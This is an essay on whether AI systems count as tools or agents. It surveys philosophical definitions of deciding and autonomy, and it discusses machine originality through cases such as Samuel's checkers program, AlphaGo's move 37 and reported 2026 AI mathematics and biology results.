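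People who regarded computers as aids to thought knew that the machines ran unattended and followed conditional instructions. To them, the important thing was which parts of the work a person kept. In 1957, Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He took several hours to put the results of six experiments on speech intelligibility into comparable form, and then a few seconds to see what he needed to know. He proposed that computers should do the clerical work while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses, chose the criteria and judged the results.

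Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, wanted to improve the whole process of solving problems. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) treats a person and their tools, concepts and methods as a single system. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) defines augmentation as increasing someone's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. Writing prose, for example, involves smaller processes such as planning, composing and dictating. On Engelbart's account, people combine their basic abilities with those of their artefacts, so a person could leave some of these processes to a machine and still be the writer.

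Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, called the computer "a bicycle for the mind". He had seen a comparison of how efficiently different animals travel, in which a person on foot did badly but a person on a bicycle beat them all. The analogy suits a word processor, because a clerk using one still types every word of a reply. It suits an AI agent less well, because a cyclist has to pedal and steer the whole way and an agent's user does not.

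O'Reilly defends the tool view on the grounds that a person starts the work, wants the result and judges it. This defence still fits the post room, even with the agent in charge of the letters. The manager can check a sample of replies and change the instructions. Licklider proposed this division of labour, and it holds as long as someone actually judges the results.

Licklider didn't expect the partnership to last. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. He expected the partnership to fill the years until then, perhaps 15, but possibly 10 or 500. He also denied that it was the old relation of a person to a tool. Earlier machines had been "mere extensions" of the arm and the eye, but in some automated systems of his day the remaining people were "there more to help than to be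 helped". A clerk who handles only the letters that the classifier can't place is in much the same position.

### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

Some researchers reject the agent view without comparing AI to a hand tool. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to think of large models as intelligent agents, and compares them with two older kinds of technology. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and library catalogues, give people access to information that others have produced. Social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, condense what many people know and do into something simple enough to act on. For example, the price of bread reflects harvests, wages and fuel costs, and a shopper can use it without knowing about any of them.

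A large language model does both, according to Farrell and colleagues. It condenses an enormous body of human writing, losing much of the detail, and can then rearrange it, such as by turning ornate prose into plain language. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, describes such models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". If you ask a chatbot to help with a job application, you are dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. The water company's agent can likewise write a decent apology because so many people have written apologies before.

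Unlike a knife, which cuts because it has a sharp edge, a language model depends on what other people have written and on the workers who rated its answers. Comparing the model to a market accounts for this dependence. It also weakens one argument for the agent view, because it shows that a model isn't an agent merely because nobody wrote its behaviour. Nobody writes out the behaviour of a market either, and nobody can fully explain a particular price, but few people conclude that the market has a mind.

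It also draws attention to people who never use the system but feel its effects. Farrell and Shalizi describe how grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators bought from farmers, then mixed just enough good grain into poor batches to raise them to a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a system that looked merely technical. The water company's customers didn't choose its trays either, and a customer whose problem fits none of them may wait the longest. Careful users won't solve problems of this kind. People developed institutions such as libel law, peer review and deposit insurance for earlier technologies.

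The comparison with a library catalogue is weaker when a model acts, for example by booking an engineer, which a catalogue doesn't do. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that language models were no more agents than card catalogues were, though they accepted that future systems might be more like agents. Companies have since built AI agents out of these same models, so it is hard to separate the models in use now from the hypothetical future agents.

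Bureaucracies refuse claims and send letters through officials, whom other people can question. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes provincial officials in China who manipulate economic statistics to help their careers, because their superiors reward growth. The people whose writing went into a language model did that writing earlier, and none of them is present when the model produces a reply.

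Farrell and Shalizi also imagine officials using a language model to interpret policy. The model might produce a plausible, detailed explanation of how China's "dual circulation" economic strategy applies to makers of ball bearings, even if senior officials had never written guidance on this. An official who followed the explanation would carry out a policy that nobody in the government had chosen.

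## What counts as a decision made by a machine

The water company's AI agent booked an engineer for Thursday, one of several possible days. If a choice is the selection of one option among several by any process, this was a choice. On the agent view, it was also a decision. Many defenders of the tool view would accept that the software selected Thursday but deny that it decided anything.

Engineers and philosophers define deciding in very different ways. Some definitions depend only on what a system does, while others require something inside it, such as an intention. Six cases help show how the definitions differ: a knife, a thermostat, a chess program, a loan-scoring model (which estimates how likely an applicant is to default), a guide dog, and an AI agent that books travel.

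### Deciding as behaviour

Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about philosophy and AI, observes that people increasingly describe machines as agents of one kind or another. In computer science the word has a modest meaning. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook on AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through actuators, such as motors or a screen. A percept is what the agent takes in at a given moment. The agent function gives an action for every possible history of percepts:

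f : P* → A

Here P* is the set of all percept histories and A is the set of available actions. Russell and Norvig's example is a vacuum cleaner that moves between two squares and can detect which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. One possible function makes it suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. In this sense, choosing an action just means producing the action that the function gives for the percept history so far.

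Russell and Norvig knew that this notion of an agent is broad. They say one could view a calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when someone types "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They meant the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way of dividing the world into agents and everything else. In *Agents*, a section of another AI textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth count anything that acts in an environment as an agent, including the wind, gravity and a lamp.

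Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set a higher standard but still avoid questions about minds. They require three abilities:

- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something has these abilities depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features one chooses to observe. For example, someone who plays every week against a chess program that learns will see its play change. Its programmer may see a single fixed rule that updates a table of numbers after each game. The program is adaptable at the player's level but not at the programmer's, and both views are correct. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, uses their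 method to separate the user's view of a system from the designer's.

Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, objects that an octopus's tentacles also meet the three criteria. If that is right, the criteria are too broad, since most people would say the octopus is the agent and a tentacle is part of it.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, you use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it will work as designed, so you can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Chess players do this when they say that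 a program won't take a knight because it knows it would lose a rook. In Dennett's view, having beliefs is just being reliably predictable in this way.

Not everything counts as a believer on this test. Dennett imagines describing a lectern as believing it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. The description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that, so the beliefs and desires add nothing. A knife in a drawer fails the test for the same reason.

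A thermostat is harder to exclude. Dennett is willing to say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, though an engineer can predict its behavior perfectly well without attributing beliefs or desires to it. He adds that its "beliefs" are barely about heat, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose we gave it a way to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it would become harder to use for anything but heating, and it would make more sense to say that its beliefs were about heat.

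Dennett's critics worried that, on his account, whether something has beliefs depends on how clever the observer is. He answered that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it then predicts is an objective fact. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who broadly agreed with him, added the condition that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires must group together behaviour that no single mechanism explains. A hungry animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but "it wants food" does. A simple thermostat doesn't meet the condition, because one mechanism explains everything it does.

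### Deciding as intention or judgement

Many philosophers think accounts like these leave out the most important part, which is intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an agent, on the standard conception, is a being that can act intentionally, which usually means acting for a reason. If you turn on a light and so alert a burglar you didn't know was there, alerting the burglar counts as something you did because you turned on the light intentionally.

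On the standard theory, an act is intentional if the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, cause it in the right way. An example from the philosopher Donald Davidson shows why the last condition matters. A climber is holding another man on a rope and intends to let go to rid himself of the weight. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens before he does anything. His intention caused his hand to open, but he didn't act. Anyone watching would have seen the same movement if he had let go deliberately.

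Margaryan requires an agent to have forethought, intention, reflection on its own conduct and "self-reactiveness", which roughly means keeping that conduct on course.

Francis reserves the word "decision" for people. He says a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using either "well-defined criteria" or "statistical inferences", whereas a decision also "demands a practical evaluation", which requires practical wisdom, or what Greek philosophers called *phronesis*. His example is software that helps judges rule on whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence at home. It predicts reoffending from categories such as the type of offence and behaviour in prison, and it may have access to the prisoner's ethnic origin and credit rating. An unpaid parking fine from years ago can affect the result. Francis objects that people are always developing and can surprise us,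 which he thinks a machine cannot take into account.

A judge can also choose by a fixed criterion, for example by releasing every prisoner with a low score and nobody else. So putting a person at the end of the process doesn't guarantee that anyone makes a decision in Francis's sense.

### Six cases

Some of the verdicts below are debatable, but they show roughly where each account draws the line.

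| Case | Perceives and acts | Interactive, autonomous and adaptable | Predictable from beliefs and aims | Forethought, intention and self-reflection | Practical wisdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | no | no | no | no | no |
| Thermostat | yes | only if it learns | barely | no | no |
| Chess program | yes | only if it learns | yes | looks ahead, but no sign of the rest | no |
| Loan-scoring model | yes | only if it retrains itself | barely | no | no |
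| Guide dog | yes | yes | yes | some forethought, the rest uncertain | probably not |
| AI agent booking travel | yes | depends on the level of abstraction | yes | disputed | disputed |

Russell and Norvig's definition separates the knife from everything else. It supports the claim that AI is unlike a knife, but only in a way that also applies to thermostats. Harari treats the ability to make decisions as new in AI. Thermostats have been switching boilers on and off for generations, so he must have a stronger definition in mind.

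The loan-scoring model is about as agent-like as the thermostat. It takes in an application, produces a number and does nothing more until the next one arrives. Yet its output can determine whether someone can buy a house, so how much a choice matters has little to do with how agent-like the system is.

Guide dogs are a difficult case for the stricter accounts. Trainers teach them to refuse a command to step into the road when a car is coming. The dog disobeys its owner because of something the owner can't see, and most people would call that a decision. Dogs have some forethought. Poole and Mackworth, in *Agent Design Space*, note that a dog that comes when called is working for a later reward, though it probably doesn't pursue goals months ahead. We don't know whether a dog reflects on its own conduct. Davidson thought that only beings with language have beliefs and intentions, which would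 rule out the dog. One could accept that and say that the dog merely chooses, but this uses "decide" more narrowly than people ordinarily do.

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to get her from London to Lisbon by Friday evening for under £300. The agent drafts a plan and finds that direct flights cost too much, so it tries a flight to Porto and a train from there. It checks the result, sees that she would have only 25 minutes to reach the station, and picks a later train. From the outside, the agent seems to think ahead and then review its own work. Whether it is autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense depends on who is looking. The customer sees it carry on for ten minutes without any input from her, while a programmer sees that every step responds to some search result.

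Margaryan holds that machines aren't currently capable of forethought or self-reflection, so these words must refer to more than outward behaviour. The climber shows why someone might require more, since the same movement can be an act or an accident. But then we need a way to find out what is happening inside, and people disagree about what to look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that those who regard beliefs and intentions as real inner states find it far from obvious whether artificial systems have them. Dennett avoids this problem because he requires only successful prediction.

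Some accounts that exclude computers are easier to check. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, whose view the encyclopedia also describes, require even a minimal agent to maintain itself through its own metabolism. Bacteria meet this requirement, but no existing computer does. The requirement may describe well what living things have in common, but it is of little use to a customer who wants to know whether the software might book the wrong train.

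It may be better to give each system a profile than to look for a single line. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes a profile with five dimensions: how goal-directed a system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it can act for reasons. A chess program scores well on goals and planning but can affect only a chessboard. A guide dog plans less far ahead but can stop its owner from walking in front of a bus. An AI agent's profile depends partly on what people give it access to, such as a credit card.

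### Autonomy and the role left to the user

"Autonomy" means different things to different authors. Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own percepts. Their example is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and then drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of interruptions. Nobody supervises the wasp, but it has little autonomy in this sense because it can't learn that its plan is failing.

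*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an AI agent to work without its user. It distinguishes five levels, each named after the user's remaining role, and illustrates them with the example of someone asking for help to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
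|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research. The agent suggests search terms, and summarises reports on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking for the user's views. The user can pause it or request changes but can't take over. |
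| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it needs something such as a password or approval of the report's format. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read a log of its activity and switch it off, but nothing else. |

The model, the software it can use and the request are the same at all five levels. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, since even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They count anything that prompts an action as an intention, to avoid arguing about whether machines have true intentions. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy.

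At level 1, the customer planning the trip to Lisbon compares the routes herself and the software helps fill in the forms. At level 4, the software picks the route and asks her to approve the payment. At level 5, it books the trip without asking her, and she learns the route when the tickets arrive. She might reasonably call the software a tool in the first case and an agent in the last, although the model is the same throughout. "Tool" and "agent" would then describe an arrangement between a person and a system, much as "tenant" describes someone's position and not what kind of person they are.

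The tool itself still matters because it limits how much a person can delegate to it. A knife cannot be set to cut some vegetables on its own and wait for approval before cutting others. With an AI agent, someone has to choose a level of autonomy, and the convenience of higher levels is a large part of what companies are selling.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when users made most of the execution decisions, compared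 with about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

The classifier recorded who settled each point, not whether they exercised judgement, so "decision" has a limited meaning in these figures. The classifier was itself an AI model reading transcripts. The study also left out sessions that ran without a user present, where Claude's share of decisions was presumably higher.

Users also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. According to a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, experienced users of Claude Code more often let it work without approving each action, but also interrupt it more often. In the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause.

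The official level can overstate what the user does. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention and agree to whatever the agent proposes. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval before it can make money is about as risky as one that needs none. They suggest that an independent body should certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent got new software tools or moved to a new environment, whereas a knife doesn't need a new safety test when it is used somewhere else.

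### What depends on the answer

The thin definitions are probably enough for questions about control. The customer needs to know which choices the software will make without her, what it can choose from, and whether she can stop it in time, and none of this depends on whether the software has intentions. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 1996) describes an accident reported in 1981 at a factory in Akashi, Japan, where a malfunctioning robot arm crushed a repairman who hadn't shut it down properly. Engineers can keep people out of the reach of such an arm without any theory of its mind.

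Blame seems to require more than beliefs and purposes. Dennett argues that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match, had beliefs and purposes concerning chess. He credits the win to Deep Blue rather than to its principal designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, because Hsu didn't find the winning moves. At one point Deep Blue captured a stray pawn while Kasparov was attacking its king, which Dennett says Hsu would never have dared to do. But he holds that moral responsibility also requires beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires, and Deep Blue showed little sign of these. Floridi and Sanders go further and allow a machine's action to be evil without the machine being responsible for it.

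Defenders of the tool view reply that talk of machine decisions hides the people behind them. Suppose a bank earns £90 from a loan if the customer repays it and loses £910 if not. If p is the probability of default, the bank breaks even when 90(1 − p) = 910p, which gives p = 0.09. The managers therefore set the software to refuse anyone whose estimated risk is above 9 per cent. The model estimates one applicant's risk at 9.4 per cent, so the software refuses her. If the bank tells her that the computer decided, she won't learn that managers set the limit, that developers chose which facts about her to use, or that someone abolished the appeals desk to save money. Any of these people could have acted differently, and she could ask them why they didn't.

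Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, makes a similar point about groups of AI agents. A "reviewer" agent reviews because someone has given it that role, instructions and permissions, not because it belongs to a profession. If a law firm uses agents to review contracts, its lawyers remain accountable for the advice. But Liu also thinks treating these systems as neutral tools is a mistake.

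The reply is convincing for the loan, where people fixed the options and the cut-off in advance. It is less convincing for the trip to Lisbon, because neither the customer nor the developers had considered going through Porto. Saying that the developers decided on that route would be like saying that Hsu found Deep Blue's winning moves. The customer and the developers decided only to let the software pick a route, without knowing which one it would be.

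## Whether a machine can decide something new

Nobody planned the route through Porto in advance, but many people would still deny that the software came up with anything. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of this view in 1843, before there were any working computers. She had translated an article about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, and added long notes of her own. In these *Notes by the Translator*, she warned readers not to exaggerate the machine's powers. The engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, but can do whatever people know how to order it to perform.

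Lovelace thought the engine could tell people things they didn't already know. Astronomers had calculated about 295 numbers that describe irregularities in the Moon's motion, but their results matched exactly for only about a third of them. For 14 of the numbers, they disagreed even on whether the sign was plus or minus. The engine would remove such errors, and it needed only the sequence of operations, so nobody had to have done the sums before. She even thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the rules of harmony in a form it could use. In each case, though, a person had to supply the method. The engine had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths", so it couldn't reach a theorem unless someone had told it how.

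Turing (1950) agreed that Lovelace had no evidence that the Analytical Engine could originate anything, but pointed out that this doesn't prove it couldn't. The engine was in effect a universal machine, so if any digital computer can originate something, the engine could have too, given enough storage and speed.

Turing then considered two variants of Lovelace's objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything "really new". Turing replied by asking who could be certain that their own original work hadn't grown from a seed planted by a teacher, or come from following well-known principles. The second is that a machine can never "take us by surprise". Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had hurriedly assumed something, such as that two voltages were the same, and had forgotten the assumption by the time of the experiment.

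The reply about surprise is weaker than it seems, because things that originate nothing can also surprise us, such as a puddle that turns out to be deeper than we thought. Turing's better argument was that philosophers and mathematicians are especially likely to assume, wrongly, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet centuries of play haven't exhausted their consequences. So a machine that only works out the consequences of what people gave it might still find something that people would never have found.

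### The checkers program that beat its author

In the late 1950s Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers. The mathematician Norbert Wiener cited such programs as evidence against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it (*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, *Science*, 1960).

Burck (1964) explains in *Will the computer outwit man?* that Samuel's program looked ahead at possible moves, replies and counter-replies. It couldn't examine them all, because a game involves about 10^40 choices. A program like this needs a way to judge the positions it can reach. In one method Wiener describes, the program weights several factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and then reviews past games to find the weights that best match the wins.

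In an invented example, the program multiplies its lead in pieces and its lead in available moves by a weight each, then adds the results. With both weights at 1, a position that is one piece ahead but two moves behind scores −1. Another position, level on pieces but one move ahead, scores 1, so the program ranks it higher. If the program then learns from past games to raise the weight on pieces to 5, the first position scores 3 and ranks higher, since the second still scores 1. The programmer chose the two factors and the method of learning, but did not choose between the positions.

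According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could beat the people who had written them. He admitted that they were clumsy near the end of a game and could consider only a rigid list of factors. But he thought they showed originality in their tactics and in how they weighted those factors. This worried him because machines work so fast. He thought people may in principle be able to understand every machine they build, but might not do so until long after it has finished its task, like a driver who can't react before the car hits a wall.

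Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except in rare malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

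By 1964 the program consistently beat Samuel, who had not changed his mind. According to Burck, Samuel thought it won because its perfect memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Samuel also thought that teaching a machine to be intelligent seemed to take more understanding than the machine would have, so people would necessarily stay on top. In draft comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) still accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

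Samuel and Wiener hardly disagreed about what the program did. Samuel had put in the rules, the search and the learning method. He can't have put in the particular moves that beat him, since he would have had to think of them first. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true only if everything that follows from a set of instructions counts as put in, but by that standard Samuel's teachers might also have put in the checkers program.

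Samuel could answer that people have a will and so aren't merely working out what others gave them. The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon denied this difference. By Burck's account, they held that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, because genes program people at birth and experience programs them after that. Philosophers still argue about the will, but whoever is right, a program without one can play a checkers move that its author didn't foresee.

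### New to whom?

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Boden (2004) defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or objects that are new, surprising and valuable. She calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as we know, nobody has had it before. If a twelve-year-old girl who had never read *Macbeth* compared sleep to someone mending a frayed sleeve, Boden would still credit her with imagination, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first.

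Boden's psychological creativity requires an idea to be new to whoever has it, which here would be the machine. Arguments about tools are usually about the people around the machine, so it helps to ask which of those people the result is new to.

| New to | Example | Argument that needs this sense |
|---|---|---|
| The user | A calculator's answer to a long multiplication | The user did not settle the result |
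| The designer | A checkers move that Samuel had not foreseen | The makers of a machine cannot foresee everything it will do |
| The world | A proof of a theorem that nobody had proved | AI can create something, and does more than rearrange what exists |

Novelty to the user is common, since even a calculator gives people answers they didn't know. The route through Porto was new to the customer and the developers, although trains run between Porto and Lisbon every day. Choosing it was still a novel decision, meaning a choice that neither the user nor the designer specified or foresaw.

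Wiener's worry requires only this kind of novelty. If an AI agent deletes a company's customer records, it makes a mistake that careless employees have made before, but that doesn't reduce the harm to the company. Francis and Harari need the stronger sense of novelty when they argue about creation. Harari said that AI can invent new kinds of knives, and a kind that already exists wouldn't count.

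It is also easy to produce something new to the world if nothing else matters. Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, makes up a sentence about deckchairs on a mountain and artificial flowers three miles away. Probably nobody had thought of it before, but any competent speaker of English could have. She contrasts such sentences with ideas that nobody could have had without first changing the existing rules of a subject. Her example from music is the move from tonal harmony, in which each piece has a home key, to atonality. Between these extremes, someone can explore an established way of thinking and find possibilities in it that nobody had noticed.

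### Why a die solves nothing

The roll of a die is unpredictable. A well-shuffled pack of cards is almost certainly in an order no pack has been in before, since there are about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, but nobody thinks the person who shuffled it has invented anything.

Unpredictable behaviour doesn't have to be random either. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that followed fixed rules to answer any sixteen-figure number with another, though its replies didn't solve any problem. He defied anyone to learn enough from those replies to predict the next one.

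Dice have no tendency to land on the right answer. Suppose a maze has ten junctions, each with six exits, only one of which is correct. Someone who rolls a die at each junction will get through without a mistake about once in 60 million attempts, because 6^10 is 60,466,176. A program that gets through maze after maze on the first attempt isn't guessing, even if its programmer couldn't have found the way.

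Boden makes a similar point about ideas. Combining two at random is like shaking marbles in a bag, and the result is worth keeping only if some intelligible link connects them. But chance can still supply the candidates. The "evolutionary" programs she describes change their own rules at random and use the best results as the starting point for the next round. The program can pick the best results itself when the task is to locate leaks in oil pipelines, but a person usually has to pick when the results are pictures, because nobody can state aesthetic standards clearly enough for a program to apply them.

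The best evidence of machine originality comes from games and mathematics, partly because those fields have clear tests of success. A game has a winner, and a computer can check a proof written out in enough detail, but nobody has an equally clear test for a good novel.

### Move 37

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players of the board game Go, four games to one. The most famous moment was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, puts the chance of that move at 1 in 10,000 and says the move upended centuries of traditional wisdom.

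AlphaGo began by imitating people. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, its developers trained a network on 30 million board positions from 160,000 human games, pairing each position with the move the player made. A program trained only this way would probably not have played move 37, which human players would hardly ever choose. AlphaGo then improved by playing millions of games against itself.

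During the match, AlphaGo sampled possible continuations partly at random to estimate how good each move was, so chance affected which continuations it examined. But it played move 37 because its estimates favoured the move, whereas a die would have had no such reason. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move's estimated value must have been very high to overcome the low probability that a human would play it.

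The rules of Go had always allowed move 37, so in Boden's terms AlphaGo was exploring an existing space, as good human players do. Lee did the same in the fourth game with his 78th move, which Google DeepMind rates as equally improbable and which helped him win. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls move 37 "a single creative play". As the head of Google DeepMind, he has an obvious interest in describing it that way, but no person had taught AlphaGo the move.

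### Proofs that nobody had

Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would discover an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. He had some grounds for optimism, because in 1956 he, Newell and J. C. Shaw had introduced a program that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's work on the foundations of mathematics. Burck reports that at least one of the program's proofs was shorter and more elegant than theirs. But Russell and Whitehead had already proved the theorems, and Simon's date was far too early.

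The strongest evidence is a proof, from autumn 2026, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had proved it with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

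Claude could not have retrieved this proof from its training data, because nobody had one. Samuel's idea that the teacher must understand more than the machine doesn't fit this case, since the people who trained Claude didn't know how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Lovelace's condition that someone must know the series of operations beforehand no longer holds.

The case also fits Wiener's point about speed, though nothing went wrong. Reading 17 million lines at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months, so mathematicians knew that the proof was correct well before anyone could have read it all.

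It is less clear how much of the originality was Claude's. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge, a professional mathematician, who says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The early choice of approach may have mattered a great deal, so the proof is better evidence of what a mathematician and a machine can do together than of what the machine would have done alone.

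People had less influence on the results that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. So for most of them, nobody suggested an approach along the way or told the model that it was getting closer to a solution.

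That is a success rate of about 9 per cent, even counting partial progress. A calculator with that rate would be useless, but luck can't explain it, because a random string of symbols has practically no chance of being a proof. The output also needed checking. OpenAI withdrew three preprints because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (November 2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

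Turing had suggested thinking about such cases by comparing a mind to a pile of nuclear fuel. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Most human minds, he thought, are like the small pile and produce on average less than one idea in reply to each idea they receive. A few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same. A model that turns one prompt into a new proof comes fairly close, although Turing imagined ideas that keep producing further ideas, and the model stops when the manuscript is finished.

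### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for editing genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic has said that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them (The New York Times, *Did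 Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

If the Copenhagen team had the finding first, it wasn't new to the world when the agents reported it. The agents might still have reached it independently, as the girl did with Shakespeare's image. Boden warns that people are often wrong about who had an idea first, because historians keep finding earlier cases. Such mistakes are even easier to make when the earlier work is unpublished.

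Mestre's suspicion about guidance matters more for the agent view. If a biologist told the agents which family of enzymes to search and what an interesting result would look like, the agents did a very large amount of sorting, but the biologist made the choice that led to the discovery. If the agents picked the family themselves, they deserve more of the credit. A full record of the instructions would show which case is closer to the truth, but the number of agents and the hours they ran are almost no help in deciding.

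### Does AI only rearrange what it finds?

In his 2024 address, Francis said that generative AI is not really generative. In his view, it searches large amounts of data for information, puts what it finds into the required style, and "does not develop new analyses or concepts". He added that it treats ideas as more valid the more often it finds them repeated, so he thought "reinforcing" would be a better word.

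This is now false as a general claim about what AI can do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a new analysis that no amount of searching would have found. Francis could reply that the proof still combines existing symbols and rules of inference. It does, but so does every proof by a human mathematician, just as every English novel rearranges familiar words. If rearranging includes this much, the claim no longer separates machines from people.

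His point about concepts is harder to assess. Riemann stated the hypothesis, and the rules for what counts as a proof predate Claude. A proof can stay entirely within an established way of thinking, or it can introduce an idea that changes the field, as atonality changed music. A computer check only establishes that each step follows, so mathematicians will have to study the proof to find out which kind it is.

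Francis was talking mainly about education, and his warning is still reasonable there. A student who asks a chatbot for an essay on the causes of the First World War will probably get the most commonly repeated explanations in tidy prose. Even a model that can produce something new may not do so when an ordinary answer satisfies the request.

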